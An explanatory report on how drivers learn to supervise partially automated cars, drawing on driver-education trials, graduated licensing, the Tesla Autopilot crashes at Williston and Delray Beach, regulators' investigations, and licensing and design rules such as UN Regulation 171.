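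The two sides disagree mostly about whom to count. Stock and colleagues counted crashes per licensed driver, while their critics counted crashes per student assigned to each group. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but students then chose whether and when to get a licence, so comparing only those with licences was no longer fair.

A driving course can appear to work on one measure and do harm on another, even if it doesn't change how well anyone drives. Suppose 80 of 100 students would get a licence anyway and drive 10,000 miles a year. The course persuades the other 20 to get one too, but they drive only 2,000 miles a year. The average licensed student now drives 8,400 miles instead of 10,000. At the same risk per mile, crashes per licensed driver fall by 16%, while total crashes rise by 5%.

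Something like this happened in DeKalb, where licensed students in the control group reported driving more than licensed students who had taken a course. But the share of students who eventually got a licence was only three percentage points higher among those who took a course. Even if those extra drivers hadn't driven at all, they would have lowered the average mileage by little more than 3%, which can't explain a 13% reduction. Students who took a course also got their licences earlier, and those who get a licence before they have much use for it may drive little in the first six months. That could explain more of the reduction, but it's still possible that the courses improved students' driving slightly for a short time.

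*Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education* (Peck, 1996) nevertheless concluded that the lessons brought no safety benefit and increased teenage accidents by encouraging teenagers to get licences earlier. Counting every student is the right method for a county deciding whether to offer the course, because the extra driving is one of the course's effects. Neither method clearly shows a teacher whether the lessons improved anyone's driving.

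The experiment compared a school course with whatever teaching families arranged for themselves, so it does not show that teaching is useless. Most of the control group got licences, which means they had learned from somebody, such as a parent or a private instructor. It is harder to explain why the students with about 20 hours of teaching did at least as well as those with more than 70.

### Courses that change who drives

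A randomised trial in New Zealand found a much larger effect on how soon students got their licences. Roberts and Kwan report that boys offered a driving course got theirs after 111 days, compared with 300 for the other boys, and girls after 105 days, compared with 415. Of the students offered the course, 16% crashed, compared with 14.5% of the rest, but with fewer than 800 students in the trial, this difference means little.

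The opposite happened in Louisiana. From 1993, the state required 15-year-olds to take a 26-hour course before they could get a licence, while those who waited until 16 needed only six hours. According to Williams and colleagues, about a third fewer 15-year-olds got licences, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11% to 20%. Crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose, so the course seems to have prevented crashes mainly by discouraging 15-year-olds from getting a licence.

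Some evidence suggests that training reduces crashes. Denmark introduced a compulsory programme in 1986 that moved from a closed course to progressively harder roads and night driving. Crashes in the affected group then fell by 35%, compared with 17% among drivers aged 25 to 54. Other changes in young people's lives could have contributed, but the difference is large. In Oregon, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compared 94,342 teenagers and found 4.3% fewer collisions among those who had taken driver education. The teenagers were not randomly assigned, so those who chose a course may have differed from those who did not.

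Walshe and colleagues are running a randomised trial in Pennsylvania, with results due after December 2027. They are comparing six hours of professional lessons on the road, a two-hour online course in anticipating hazards and staying attentive, and an online course on vehicle safety that teaches no driving skills. A phone app will count hard braking per 100 miles, a measure that deals with the mileage problem in DeKalb and requires only about 1,000 learners. However, hard braking is an indirect measure of crash risk, and it is sometimes the right response, such as when a driver brakes to avoid a child.

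The same problem could distort evaluations of lessons for supervisors. If lessons lead cautious people to use the automation more, as Greatbatch and colleagues' lessons may have, crashes per automated mile could fall without anyone supervising better. An evaluation would have to count every crash among the people offered the lessons, including crashes while driving by hand.

### Why skid training disappointed

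Skid courses teach one difficult emergency skill directly, so they are closer than a general driving course to training someone to rescue a failing car. Norway, Sweden and Finland made them compulsory. According to SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition*, the courses either had no effect on crash risk or increased it.

The Norwegian results are the most informative because they compare several courses. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) found that night-driving and slippery-road courses had no effect on accidents when they were part of basic training. In the second phase of training, the night course reduced men's accident risk for a couple of years and the slippery-road course increased it. Neither course affected women's risk.

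SWOV's explanation is that the courses are too short to make a complicated and sometimes counterintuitive manoeuvre automatic, but long enough to convince people they have mastered it, and that they then take more risks. In a Swedish experiment by Gregersen (1996), skid training raised learners' confidence without improving their skill, which supports the first part of this explanation.

Drivers can lose the safety benefit of better skills if they use them to go faster. The sideways grip a car needs in a bend rises with the square of its speed, so a driver whose training makes him confident enough to take an icy bend 10% faster needs 21% more grip. Even if he has become better at correcting skids, he may crash more often because he skids more often.

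The problem may not be limited to young men. Christensen and Glad (1996) studied a slippery-road course for drivers of heavy vehicles and found a higher accident risk among those who had taken it. All three of their analyses showed this increase, but it was statistically significant in only one.

Courses that teach drivers to prevent skids seem to do less harm than courses in recovering from them, according to SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses*. Even so, people who have taken a prevention course seem less inclined to avoid slippery conditions. Training people to supervise automation could carry a similar risk if every driver rescues the car and leaves reassured. Ending the session with some failures that drivers cannot rescue might teach them to look up earlier, though nobody has tested this with automation.

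### Graduated licensing

Graduated licensing relies more on controlling when and where people gain experience than on lessons. New drivers first practise for a minimum period with an experienced adult beside them. They may then drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers until they get a full licence. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, and most of North America followed.

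Graduated licensing tries to get novices through their most dangerous months on easier trips. Walshe and colleagues report that crash risk is highest in the first two or three months after the driving test and falls to adult levels within about two years. In a Norwegian survey by the transport research institute TØI, risk halved during the first nine or ten months of driving. People mature only a little in nine months, so most of that fall probably comes from practice.

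Crashes have fallen wherever researchers have studied graduated driver licensing. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies. The table gives the review's median reductions for 16-year-old drivers, per head of population and adjusted for trends in comparison groups, with the range in brackets.

| | First year of the scheme | Later years |
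|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 11% (6% to 29%) | 15.5% (8% to 27%) |
| Crashes with injuries | 27.5% (6% to 41%) | 21% (2% to 46%) |

The review's abstract mislabels the figures for later years as first-year figures, and other works may repeat the error. Nobody assigned drivers to these schemes at random, because a law applies to everyone in a state at once. But the reductions recur across places and types of crash, and the American schemes with more restrictions tended to reduce deaths more.

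### Better drivers, or less driving?

The crashes of any group of teenagers depend on three things:

crashes per teenager = licences per teenager × miles per licence × crashes per mile.

School courses increased the number of young people with licences. Graduated licensing reduces both that number and how much they drive, since it delays licences and forbids some trips. It also lowers crashes per mile, even if no one's driving improves, because the remaining trips are mostly in daylight and without a carload of friends. If novices also learn more under the scheme, they should crash less per mile than other drivers on the same kinds of trip, even after the limits end.

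The studies rarely measure that, but they contain some clues. Where Russell and colleagues could compare both measures, the reductions were always smaller per licensed driver than per head of population, so part of the benefit came from fewer teenagers having licences. Night-time crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 43.5% in the first year, before adjustment, compared with 26% for all crashes. A curfew alone would produce a larger fall at night, although the two figures come from different sets of places.

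Nearly all American schemes end at 18 (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2014), and crashes have fallen less among drivers of 18 and 19 than among younger ones. If the main benefit were lasting skill, one would expect more of it to continue after 18. However, the comparison is not conclusive, because some of these older drivers got their first licence at 18 and never went through a scheme. There is strong evidence that restrictions prevent crashes while they apply, but only weak evidence that they produce better drivers afterwards.

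### A licence for one machine

An ordinary car licence covers almost any car, but pilots need a type rating, a separate qualification for a particular model or family of aircraft, to command a large aircraft or a jet. To get one, they study the aircraft's systems, practise handling failures in a simulator that reproduces its cockpit, and fly a test with an examiner. In Europe, the rating lasts a year, and pilots must pass another check to renew it.

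A rating like this would address several gaps in how motorists learn to supervise. It would cover second-hand buyers as well as first owners, and the examiner could test how the driver responds to a failure. Waymo already applies the idea to remote staff by certifying them for each type of request. Ordinary licensing also offers a small precedent, since people who pass the British test in an automatic may not drive a manual.

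Regulators then have to decide when a changed machine counts as a new one. Boeing's 737 MAX shared a type rating with the previous 737, so pilots could move to it after a short computer course and no simulator training. The course did not cover a new automatic function that could repeatedly push the nose down. That function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people, and regulators later required simulator training. Software updates can change cars in a similar way, but far more often. It would be unworkable to require a new rating for every version, but if regulators ignored updates, the rating would soon no longer match the car.

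The good safety record of airlines cannot show how much type ratings contribute to it, because airlines also have two-pilot crews, pilot selection, maintenance rules and air traffic control. The 747 pilots Casner studied handled unfamiliar faults badly even though they had regular checks.

### Where the comparison with new drivers breaks down

Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018) point out in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* that most of the evidence on graduated licensing comes from places that license people young. A 50-year-old who buys a car with lane centering already knows how to read traffic, so he may need less practice spotting hazards than a 16-year-old. He is also less likely to show off to passengers. But he has habits to unlearn, such as assuming that he controls the car whenever his hands are near the wheel.

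The learner driver's companion is harder to replace when someone is learning to supervise an automated car. A parent in the passenger seat has usually driven for decades and can see that the learner is approaching a junction too fast, but few passengers know an automated car's weaknesses better than its owner does. In a silent failure, the car can't warn the driver either, because it hasn't detected the fault.

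The biggest difference between learning to drive and learning to supervise an automated car is feedback. A new driver who brakes late, stalls or drifts towards the kerb finds out at once, and this happens many times in the first week. That is probably why new drivers' risk falls so quickly without further lessons. The owner of a reliable automated car may go years without such feedback. A year without an incident is therefore a good reason to give a novice driver more freedom, but it is little evidence that a supervisor is ready for the same.

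Limits on exposure work whether or not anyone learns. If a system handles city junctions badly, keeping new users on the motorway prevents crashes at junctions from the first day, but it doesn't prepare them to supervise the system there. For that, training has to present failures that drivers don't encounter on the road, as airlines do for pilots in simulators, and it has to continue after drivers have stopped expecting failures.

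## How do societies learn from crashes and everyday use?

Most people who supervise a reliable car will never see its most dangerous failures, but across a large fleet a few people will. Other owners, carmakers, investigators and regulators can learn from those cases if they can find out what happened and why. How much they learn depends on who holds the evidence and who interprets it.

### Who learns, what and how

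Jack Stilgoe's *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018) treats new technologies as social experiments. Nobody can predict everything that will happen when people use a machine on real roads, so some of the testing takes place in public. Stilgoe argues that if an experiment is a way of producing surprises, we should ask who learns from them, what they learn and how. After the first fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, Tesla described the software as being in a "public beta phase", the software industry's term for a product that customers are still helping to test.

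Stilgoe uses "social learning" in two senses. In the first, people learn with and from one another, as Tesla owners do in forums and videos. In the second, institutions learn by making sense of something new and changing their rules. These two kinds of learning can conflict. While officials insisted that a Tesla was not a self-driving car, some owners were showing each other online how to drive it without touching the wheel.

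The software also learns, because engineers train it on examples of driving instead of writing every rule themselves. They may be unable to explain why it made a particular decision. Stilgoe sees this as a barrier to social learning, because regulators who don't know why a system failed can't easily tell which other cars might fail in the same way.

Stilgoe's main criticism is that companies have privatised the lessons by owning the data, interpreting it themselves and changing the system's limits as they see fit. When the magazine Consumer Reports called for a moratorium on Autopilot in 2016, Tesla replied that it relied on "real-world data, not speculation by media", but outsiders could not examine that data. In *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, a shorter version of his argument in Issues in Science and Technology, he contrasts this with aviation, where investigators publish the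 causes of each accident for everyone to learn from.

Public learning can also go wrong. Stilgoe retells the historian Peter Norton's account of how American cities adapted to cars in the 1920s. The car industry persuaded cities to reorganise their streets for drivers, children learned the new rules at school, and people who still crossed the street in the old way were called "jaywalkers". Much of what Americans learned from pedestrian deaths was that pedestrians should keep out of the way.

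### The crash near Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed him.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) uses the car's records to show how the driver had used the system on the trip that ended in the crash.

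| Measure | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Length of the trip | 41 minutes |
| Time with Autopilot on | 37 minutes |
| Time the car detected his hands on the wheel while Autopilot was on | 25 seconds, on seven occasions |
| Longest period between alerts with no hands detected | Nearly 6 minutes |
| Warnings to hold the wheel | Seven on the screen, six of which led to a chime |
| Last action before the crash | Raising the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds earlier |

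Stilgoe writes that Brown's hands were off the wheel for 37 minutes. Like the Teslas that Mueller and colleagues later tested, his car sensed only force on the wheel, so it may have missed a light grip. The car did not record where he was looking.

The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the impact. The lorry was probably still in its turning lane for some of that time, since a witness saw the Tesla come over a rise before the lorry began to turn. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that Brown should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 128 metres to stop, which the car would cover in 3.9 seconds without braking. Even on NHTSA's shorter estimate, an attentive driver would have had about three seconds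 to recognise the danger.

Autopilot gave no alert because it never identified the lorry. Tesla had designed its emergency braking mainly for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and none of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed had designed theirs to brake for crossing traffic either. Brown therefore had to watch for crossing vehicles and brake for them himself.

### Read the manual, or change the car?

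The Florida police cited the lorry driver for failing to give way. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, and reported its findings in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). It had asked Tesla how the company prepared for misuse, and learned that Tesla's engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or fall asleep. NHTSA judged that Tesla had dealt adequately with the unreasonable risks, and advised drivers to read all the instructions and warnings in their manuals and to know the system's limits.

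NHTSA conceded in a footnote to that advice, however, that drivers do not always read manuals, and said manufacturers must therefore "design with the inattentive driver in mind". It also called distractions of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable.

The NTSB reached a different conclusion in September 2017. It said the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. But it also found that the automation's design had contributed to this overreliance because the design "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

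Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but neither of the two main roads he took was that kind of highway. The car let him switch it on anyway. Its software classed the highway where he died as a "preferred" road and would have let him set a speed of up to 90 mph there. An owner who learned from what the car allowed would have concluded that the road was suitable.

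NHTSA was looking for a safety defect that might justify a recall, while the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, was looking for the causes of the crash and ways to prevent another. A system's design can therefore contribute to crashes without having a defect that NHTSA would act on. NHTSA also said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

The NTSB's account is more useful for preventing another crash. The NTSB concluded that Brown either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it. Advice to read the manual helps only in the first case, and experiments with manuals by Manser and colleagues suggest that it doesn't help much even then.

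Tesla acted faster than either agency. In September 2016, less than five months after the crash, it sent every car new software that gave earlier warnings and disabled Autosteer after repeated ones. According to Stilgoe, the software also relied more on radar, which is better than a camera at detecting a white lorry against a bright sky.

But the new warning might have come too late for Brown. On a preferred road, at more than 45 mph and with no vehicle ahead, it appeared after the driver's hands had been off the wheel for two minutes. NHTSA lists use of the speed control among the signs of engagement that Tesla monitored. If Brown's last speed adjustment had restarted the two-minute count, the warning would have come about eight seconds after the impact.

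On 1 March 2019, another Tesla drove under a lorry's trailer at Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash much like the one near Williston. The NTSB again found that the design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving, and that Tesla had not limited the system to the conditions it was designed for. The NTSB had recommended such limits 18 months before the crash.

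### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. Stilgoe says users often end up in this position.

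Investigators may lean towards blaming the driver after a crash because a driver's failures can be easier to document than a machine's, whichever contributed more. At Williston, they could count the seconds for which the car had detected Brown's hands on the wheel, and could establish that he never touched the brake. They knew much less about the software. A member of the NTSB's staff said the data showed that the car had not detected the lorry, but not why.

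Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, similarly accused NHTSA of having "blamed the human" instead of Autopilot and Tesla's marketing (*In Midnight Action, NHTSA Ends Probe of Fatal Tesla Florida Crash*, 2017). This overstates what NHTSA wrote, since the agency also examined the braking, the warnings and what Tesla had done about misuse. But it did direct its main advice at drivers.

The person in the crumple zone can deserve some blame and still receive more than their share. Brown was driving 9 mph over the limit and had been told seven times on that trip to hold the wheel, and the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show. The crumple zone idea is less helpful if people use it to excuse every driver, but it gives investigators a reason to keep looking after they find a human error. Brown's family did not blame Tesla and said his accident had led to improvements that made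 the technology safer.

### What a fleet can learn

Tesla's defenders can reply that private learning works, and faster than public learning. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said of the company's cars, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." In practice, the cars send recordings to the company, and engineers use them to train and test new software, which the company then sends to every car. Human drivers have no comparable system. In the earlier example of the Dutch fleet, Tesla could study all 2,000 rescues a year.

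The clearest recent case in favour is phantom braking. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating nearly 695,000 Teslas after about 300 complaints, and Tesla issued software updates early that year. According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July, concluding that the updates appeared to have worked and that the demonstrated risk was low. Some owners may have got used to the fault and stopped reporting it, but that probably can't explain the whole fall.

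Updates do not always solve the problem. NHTSA has also been investigating crashes in which Full Self-Driving may have failed to handle poor visibility. An update meant to fix this might have prevented only three of nine such crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

Musk has also argued that delaying automated vehicles causes deaths. He claimed in 2016 that putting Autopilot in every car would prevent about half of the world's more than one million annual road deaths. He said that a journalist whose criticism put people off automated vehicles was "killing people".

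The reasoning is sound if the system really is safer. Suppose a country has *D* road deaths a year, the system would do a share *p* of the driving, and it would prevent a share *s* of the deaths that would otherwise occur in that driving. If the automated share of driving is as dangerous as the rest, a year's delay costs

*D* × *p* × *s*

lives. With 40,000 deaths, a 5% share of driving and a 20% reduction, that is 400 people. But if the system raised the risk by 20%, the same delay would save 400. The argument can't justify skipping the evidence on *s*, because its conclusion depends on it.

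Stilgoe adds that people may reasonably care about more than the total number of deaths. They accept that flying is safer than driving but still want to know why an aircraft crashed. A new technology may also prevent familiar accidents while causing new kinds, and it may harm different people from those it helps. These objections would still apply if Musk's arithmetic were right, though they would have to be very strong to justify giving up half a million lives a year.

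### Testing the safety figures

When Tesla disclosed Brown's death, it said drivers had covered 130 million miles on Autopilot before the first fatal crash, compared with one death per 94 million miles on American roads. IoT World Today (2017) objected that one death was not good statistical evidence, that the Model S had a very high safety rating, and that Tesla recommended Autopilot only for highways.

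The first objection alone makes the comparison useless. If fatal crashes occur at random, as in the earlier calculation for one owner's clean record, a first death after 130 million miles is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate between one per 35 million miles and one per 5.1 billion miles. Autopilot could have been more than twice as dangerous as average driving or more than 50 times as safe.

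IoT World Today then welcomed a result from NHTSA's investigation as "real data". Using Tesla's mileage and crash records, NHTSA had calculated that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag fell by almost 40% per mile after cars received Autosteer. The calculation used far more than one crash, but two footnotes show that it was weak evidence about Autosteer. Only about a third of the cars had been driven before they received Autosteer, so the "before" and "after" groups were largely different cars. The "after" figure also included all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on.

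Autosteer can prevent crashes only while it is on. To cut total crashes by 40% on its own, it would have had to be on during driving that would otherwise have produced at least 40% of them. That is a large share for a system intended for highways, where crashes are usually less common per mile than in towns. Tesla was also improving automatic emergency braking during the same period, which could account for part of the drop.

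The choice of roads can produce a large apparent benefit even if the automation has no effect. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on other roads, whoever is driving. If people do 90% of their automated driving on motorways but only 30% of their manual driving there, the rates are:

| | Share on motorways | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
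| Manual driving | 30% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 |

The automation looks more than twice as safe, even though it has prevented no crashes. Newer cars and more careful owners can distort a comparison in the same way. A fair test would compare the same models on the same kinds of road, with similar drivers, with the automation on and off.

A count of crashes involving automation would also have to include those that happen just after the driver takes over. Otherwise, a crash could be counted as manual driving because the driver braked a second before the impact. NHTSA included crashes that happened within 15 seconds of the car leaving Autopilot.

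### What a crash rate hides about supervisors

Even a fair crash rate would measure the car and its supervisor together. If a car needs its driver to prevent a crash once every 5,000 miles, and the driver fails one time in 1,000, it will crash about once every 5 million miles. A car that needs its driver to step in only once every 500,000 miles will crash just as often if the driver fails one time in ten. Reducing crashes would call for better software in the first case and better supervision in the second, but the crash rate doesn't show which case applies.

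Separating them requires knowing how often drivers intervene and how often the intervention was necessary. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, the moments when the technology fails and a person has to take over, but largely lets the companies decide what counts. Stilgoe notes that Tesla reported 550 miles by four test vehicles in 2016, with a disengagement about every three miles. By the end of that year, Tesla said its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot, but the public record covered only the test vehicles' miles.

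When a customer takes over from the car, the company can learn more from it than the customer does. Tesla may be able to replay the recording in a simulation and estimate what the car would have done if the customer hadn't intervened, which the customer usually never finds out.

Newer cars with cabin cameras could provide much better evidence about the people supervising them than Brown's car could. Like the companies that employ test operators, a manufacturer could count how often drivers look away from month to month. It could also record on which roads and after which updates they do so. With data from hundreds of thousands of drivers, it could test the findings of small field studies. Collecting the data would raise privacy concerns, but a company could publish totals without releasing anyone's video.

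### What outsiders can see in 2026

In its Williston report, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the automation on. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles with Level 2 or higher automation in use. It does not require them to report miles driven with the system on, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from the published reports.

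Crash reports do help regulators find problems. NHTSA based its low-visibility investigation on nine crashes. It had learned about seven of them from reports under the order or from the media, and none from complaints sent directly to the agency. But the order covers only crashes. If a car runs a red light and hits nothing, the agency may hear about it only if someone complains.

Complaints played a larger part in the investigation of Teslas that run red lights. NHTSA says in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that it opened the case on 7 October 2025 because of owners' complaints, reports under the order and media reports. The case covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports of traffic violations behind the case, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had changed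 lanes into oncoming traffic.

PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* reports Tesla's long-standing position that the system can't drive the car by itself and that drivers must always be ready to intervene. On that view, whenever a car runs a red light, its driver has also failed to stop it. NHTSA said instead that the system had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". In December 2025, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) to help assess whether the system detects and responds properly to signals, signs and lane markings.

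The investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek. That month, NHTSA widened the separate low-visibility investigation to 3.2 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek also reported that NHTSA was looking into how Tesla reports crashes. The result of that inquiry matters beyond Tesla because the public data depend on companies reporting what they know.

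Outsiders can read some of the evidence. NHTSA published the reference numbers of 44 reports behind the red-light investigation, and the NTSB publishes a file of evidence for each crash it investigates. But such reports describe only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and Tesla holds the records that could show how many similar cases went unreported.

Official investigators get more data, though still largely through the manufacturer. After Williston, the NTSB had to rely on Tesla's own software and staff to retrieve and interpret the car's data, because nobody sold a tool that could read it. After Delray Beach, Tesla supplied a 26-page report from the car's event data recorder, along with its logs, video of the road ahead and images from other cameras. That is a clear improvement for investigating a single crash, but researchers who want to know how often supervisors catch the car's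 mistakes also need records of trips without a crash, and no American rule requires Tesla to publish them.

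## How can rules and design steer what drivers learn?

After the crash near Williston, Tesla changed the attention warnings in every owner's car within five months, without owners having to read any instructions. Few other attempts to influence how drivers supervise automation work so directly. Regulators and carmakers have five main ways to do it.

| Lever | Intended effect | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
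| Instruction before use | The driver learns the system's limits and his own duties | Carmakers, some of them under UN rules |
| Licensing | New drivers study assistance systems for their test | Governments |
| Staged access | Drivers earn a feature through care and lose it through carelessness | Carmakers |
| Design | The car makes it easier to keep watching and steering than to stop | Carmakers, under pressure from regulators and insurers |
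| Names and advertising | Buyers start with realistic expectations | Regulators and licensing authorities |

The evidence is best for design, but it comes mostly from small field studies and from what drivers say they would do. There is hardly any evidence on licensing and staged access.

### The duty to inform

*UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) sets minimum requirements for approving Level 2 systems. Besides the manual, manufacturers must give drivers free, easily accessible information, such as a video or website, in language a non-technical reader can follow. It must cover the driver's responsibilities, what the system can and can't do, how the car checks the driver's attention, what each message means, and how the car behaves when the system reaches or passes its limits.

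The duty falls only on the manufacturer. The drafters concede in their introduction that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers look at the material and understand it. They still thought drivers needed specific knowledge, and named two ways to provide it. Governments could improve driver education and reassess licensed drivers, or the industry could standardise controls and messages so that a driver who knows one car can safely use another.

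The regulation itself slightly reduces what drivers have to learn by setting a common rule for what happens when they press a pedal. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system must not resume controlling the speed until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver presses the accelerator, the system must resume controlling the speed afterwards. Drivers of older cars had to work out for each model whether pressing a pedal had overridden the system or switched it off. Reducing what drivers have to learn is probably more reliable than adding another page of explanation.

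### Two questions before the first drive

Tesla tests its European owners as well as informing them. According to Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving*, a tutorial on the controls and display ends by asking drivers to select the image in which the system is active, then to say whether they are responsible for safe operation while it is active. Jalopnik presents the tutorial as a consequence of Regulation 171, but the original regulation does not require testing drivers, only informing them.

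The questions are about mode awareness and responsibility, which both matter. Some owners in Greatbatch and colleagues' focus groups believed they could stop paying attention to the road, so it is worth telling people plainly that they can't. But neither question covers the system's limits, which new owners in Carney and colleagues' study knew much less well than its functions.

A test that almost everyone passes also reveals little about those who pass it. Suppose that 70% of owners properly understand the job, that 99% of them pass, and that 90% of the others pass too because the right answers are obvious. The share of successful candidates who understand the job is then

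(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 72%,

barely more than before the quiz. If harder questions let through 90% of those who understand and only 20% of those who don't, the share rises to 91%, and about three owners in ten have to go back to the lesson. The percentages are invented, but the reason a manufacturer might prefer the easy version is real. Customers who have just paid for a feature don't enjoy failing a test on it.

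Even a hard quiz wouldn't show how a driver watches the road in his sixth month of using the system, because it would measure only what he knows while he is thinking about it. It would also give Tesla a record that he had accepted responsibility, which could help the company in a dispute after a crash. In that case the quiz would shift more of the blame onto the driver, who would be in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone, without making him better at supervising.

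A Jalopnik article proposes making drivers acknowledge their liability every time they switch the system on. That would reach borrowers and second-hand buyers, whom a single quiz may miss, but people soon learn to dismiss a message they see every day. Tesla could find out what works by giving randomly chosen owners a longer quiz, or a repeat quiz after three months, and comparing how often the cabin camera detects each group looking away.

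### Changing the driving test

The European Union will test learner drivers on driver-assistance systems. Its new driving licence directive entered into force on 25 November 2025, according to *Updated driving licence directive 2025* (2025), a note from ECOO, the European association of optometrists and opticians. The European Parliament lists these systems among the test's new subjects, alongside blind spots, opening doors safely and phone distraction. The trade publication Trans.info adds that the theory test will cover both the role of these systems and their limitations.

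Member states have until 26 November 2028 to write the directive into national law, and another year to start applying it. Even then, it will be slow to reach the drivers who supervise automated vehicles. The European Union's licensing rules cover more than 250 million drivers. If people drive for about 50 years, about 5 million new drivers take the test each year, so by late 2034 only about one driver in ten would have studied the new subjects. Middle-aged buyers of expensive cars with lane centering usually would not have studied them.

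A general theory test also can't cover the particular car a learner will drive or its software version. It might teach that a camera can miss a stationary vehicle or that the driver remains responsible, and leave the rest to the manufacturer. These general lessons are still useful, since a new driver will probably own or borrow several makes of car.

Experts disagree about how much the licence should cover. A 2020 analysis of training needs, summarised by SWOV, concluded that special training could be worthwhile but need not be part of driving lessons or the licence. In a separate study, driving examiners unanimously wanted attention paid to the most common assistance systems. Examiners see what learners do in modern cars, but they may also tend to favour a wider role for their own test.

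The directive's eyesight rules may also matter for drivers who supervise automation. ECOO welcomes the emphasis on adequate eyesight throughout a driver's life, not only at the first application. A driver who buys automation because their eyesight is failing still needs to see well enough to supervise it, and a quiz about the controls would not detect poor eyesight.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with cars that don't need a supervisor. A car can qualify as self-driving under the Act only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is then generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but has to take over when the car gives proper notice. The driver of a Level 2 car remains an ordinary driver and needs no new qualification. The Act contributes to supervision mainly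 by making this boundary clear, so that people should know whether they have to watch.

China has also focused on regulating the car. Its industry ministry published a draft national standard for "combined driver assistance", the Chinese term for Level 2, in September 2025. The draft would require cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes. None of these three approaches requires licensed drivers to show that they can supervise the system.

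### Earning access

Carmakers can test people in ways that licensing authorities can't, because the car records how they drive. From the autumn of 2021, Tesla used a Safety Score out of 100 to decide which American owners could use its FSD Beta software. Drivers lost points for actions such as braking hard, turning sharply, following too closely and setting off collision warnings. Tesla first admitted drivers with perfect scores, then gradually lowered the threshold. In November 2022 it dropped the score requirement for North American owners who had bought the feature.

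Apart from a penalty for ignoring Autopilot's warnings until it shut the driver out, the score measured how people drove by hand. Driving smoothly is a different skill from watching a machine for an hour, although somebody who brakes gently may well be a conscientious supervisor too. The score could also reward the wrong choice. Some owners said they were tempted to drive through an amber light because braking hard would lose them points.

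If the first drivers admitted had few crashes, that wouldn't show that they had learned anything from the score requirement. Tesla picked careful drivers, and people who knew they could lose access had a reason to drive carefully. To separate these effects from learning, Tesla would have had to admit some lower-scoring drivers at random and compare them with the rest.

Some Chinese makers have required owners to complete a lesson, or to drive a minimum distance with simpler functions, before unlocking more demanding ones. This resembles graduated licensing, which keeps beginners on easier trips at first. A distance requirement gives a driver plenty of practice with the controls but little with failures. If the minimum were 1,000 km, a driver would receive about 200 attention reminders over that distance, at the rate in Mueller and colleagues' Tesla study. If he had to intervene to prevent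 a failure once every 10,000 miles, he would have only a 6% chance of doing so before he qualified. Limiting him to motorways would still keep him away from junctions where he might have to intervene, but he would reach his first junction with no practice in intervening there.

Suspensions, by contrast, take access away. Regulation 171 sets a low minimum. If a car has begun bringing itself to a stop more than once because the driver did not respond, the system must stay off until the driver restarts the car. The ten-day suspension that the Slovenske novice reporter could have received is stricter.

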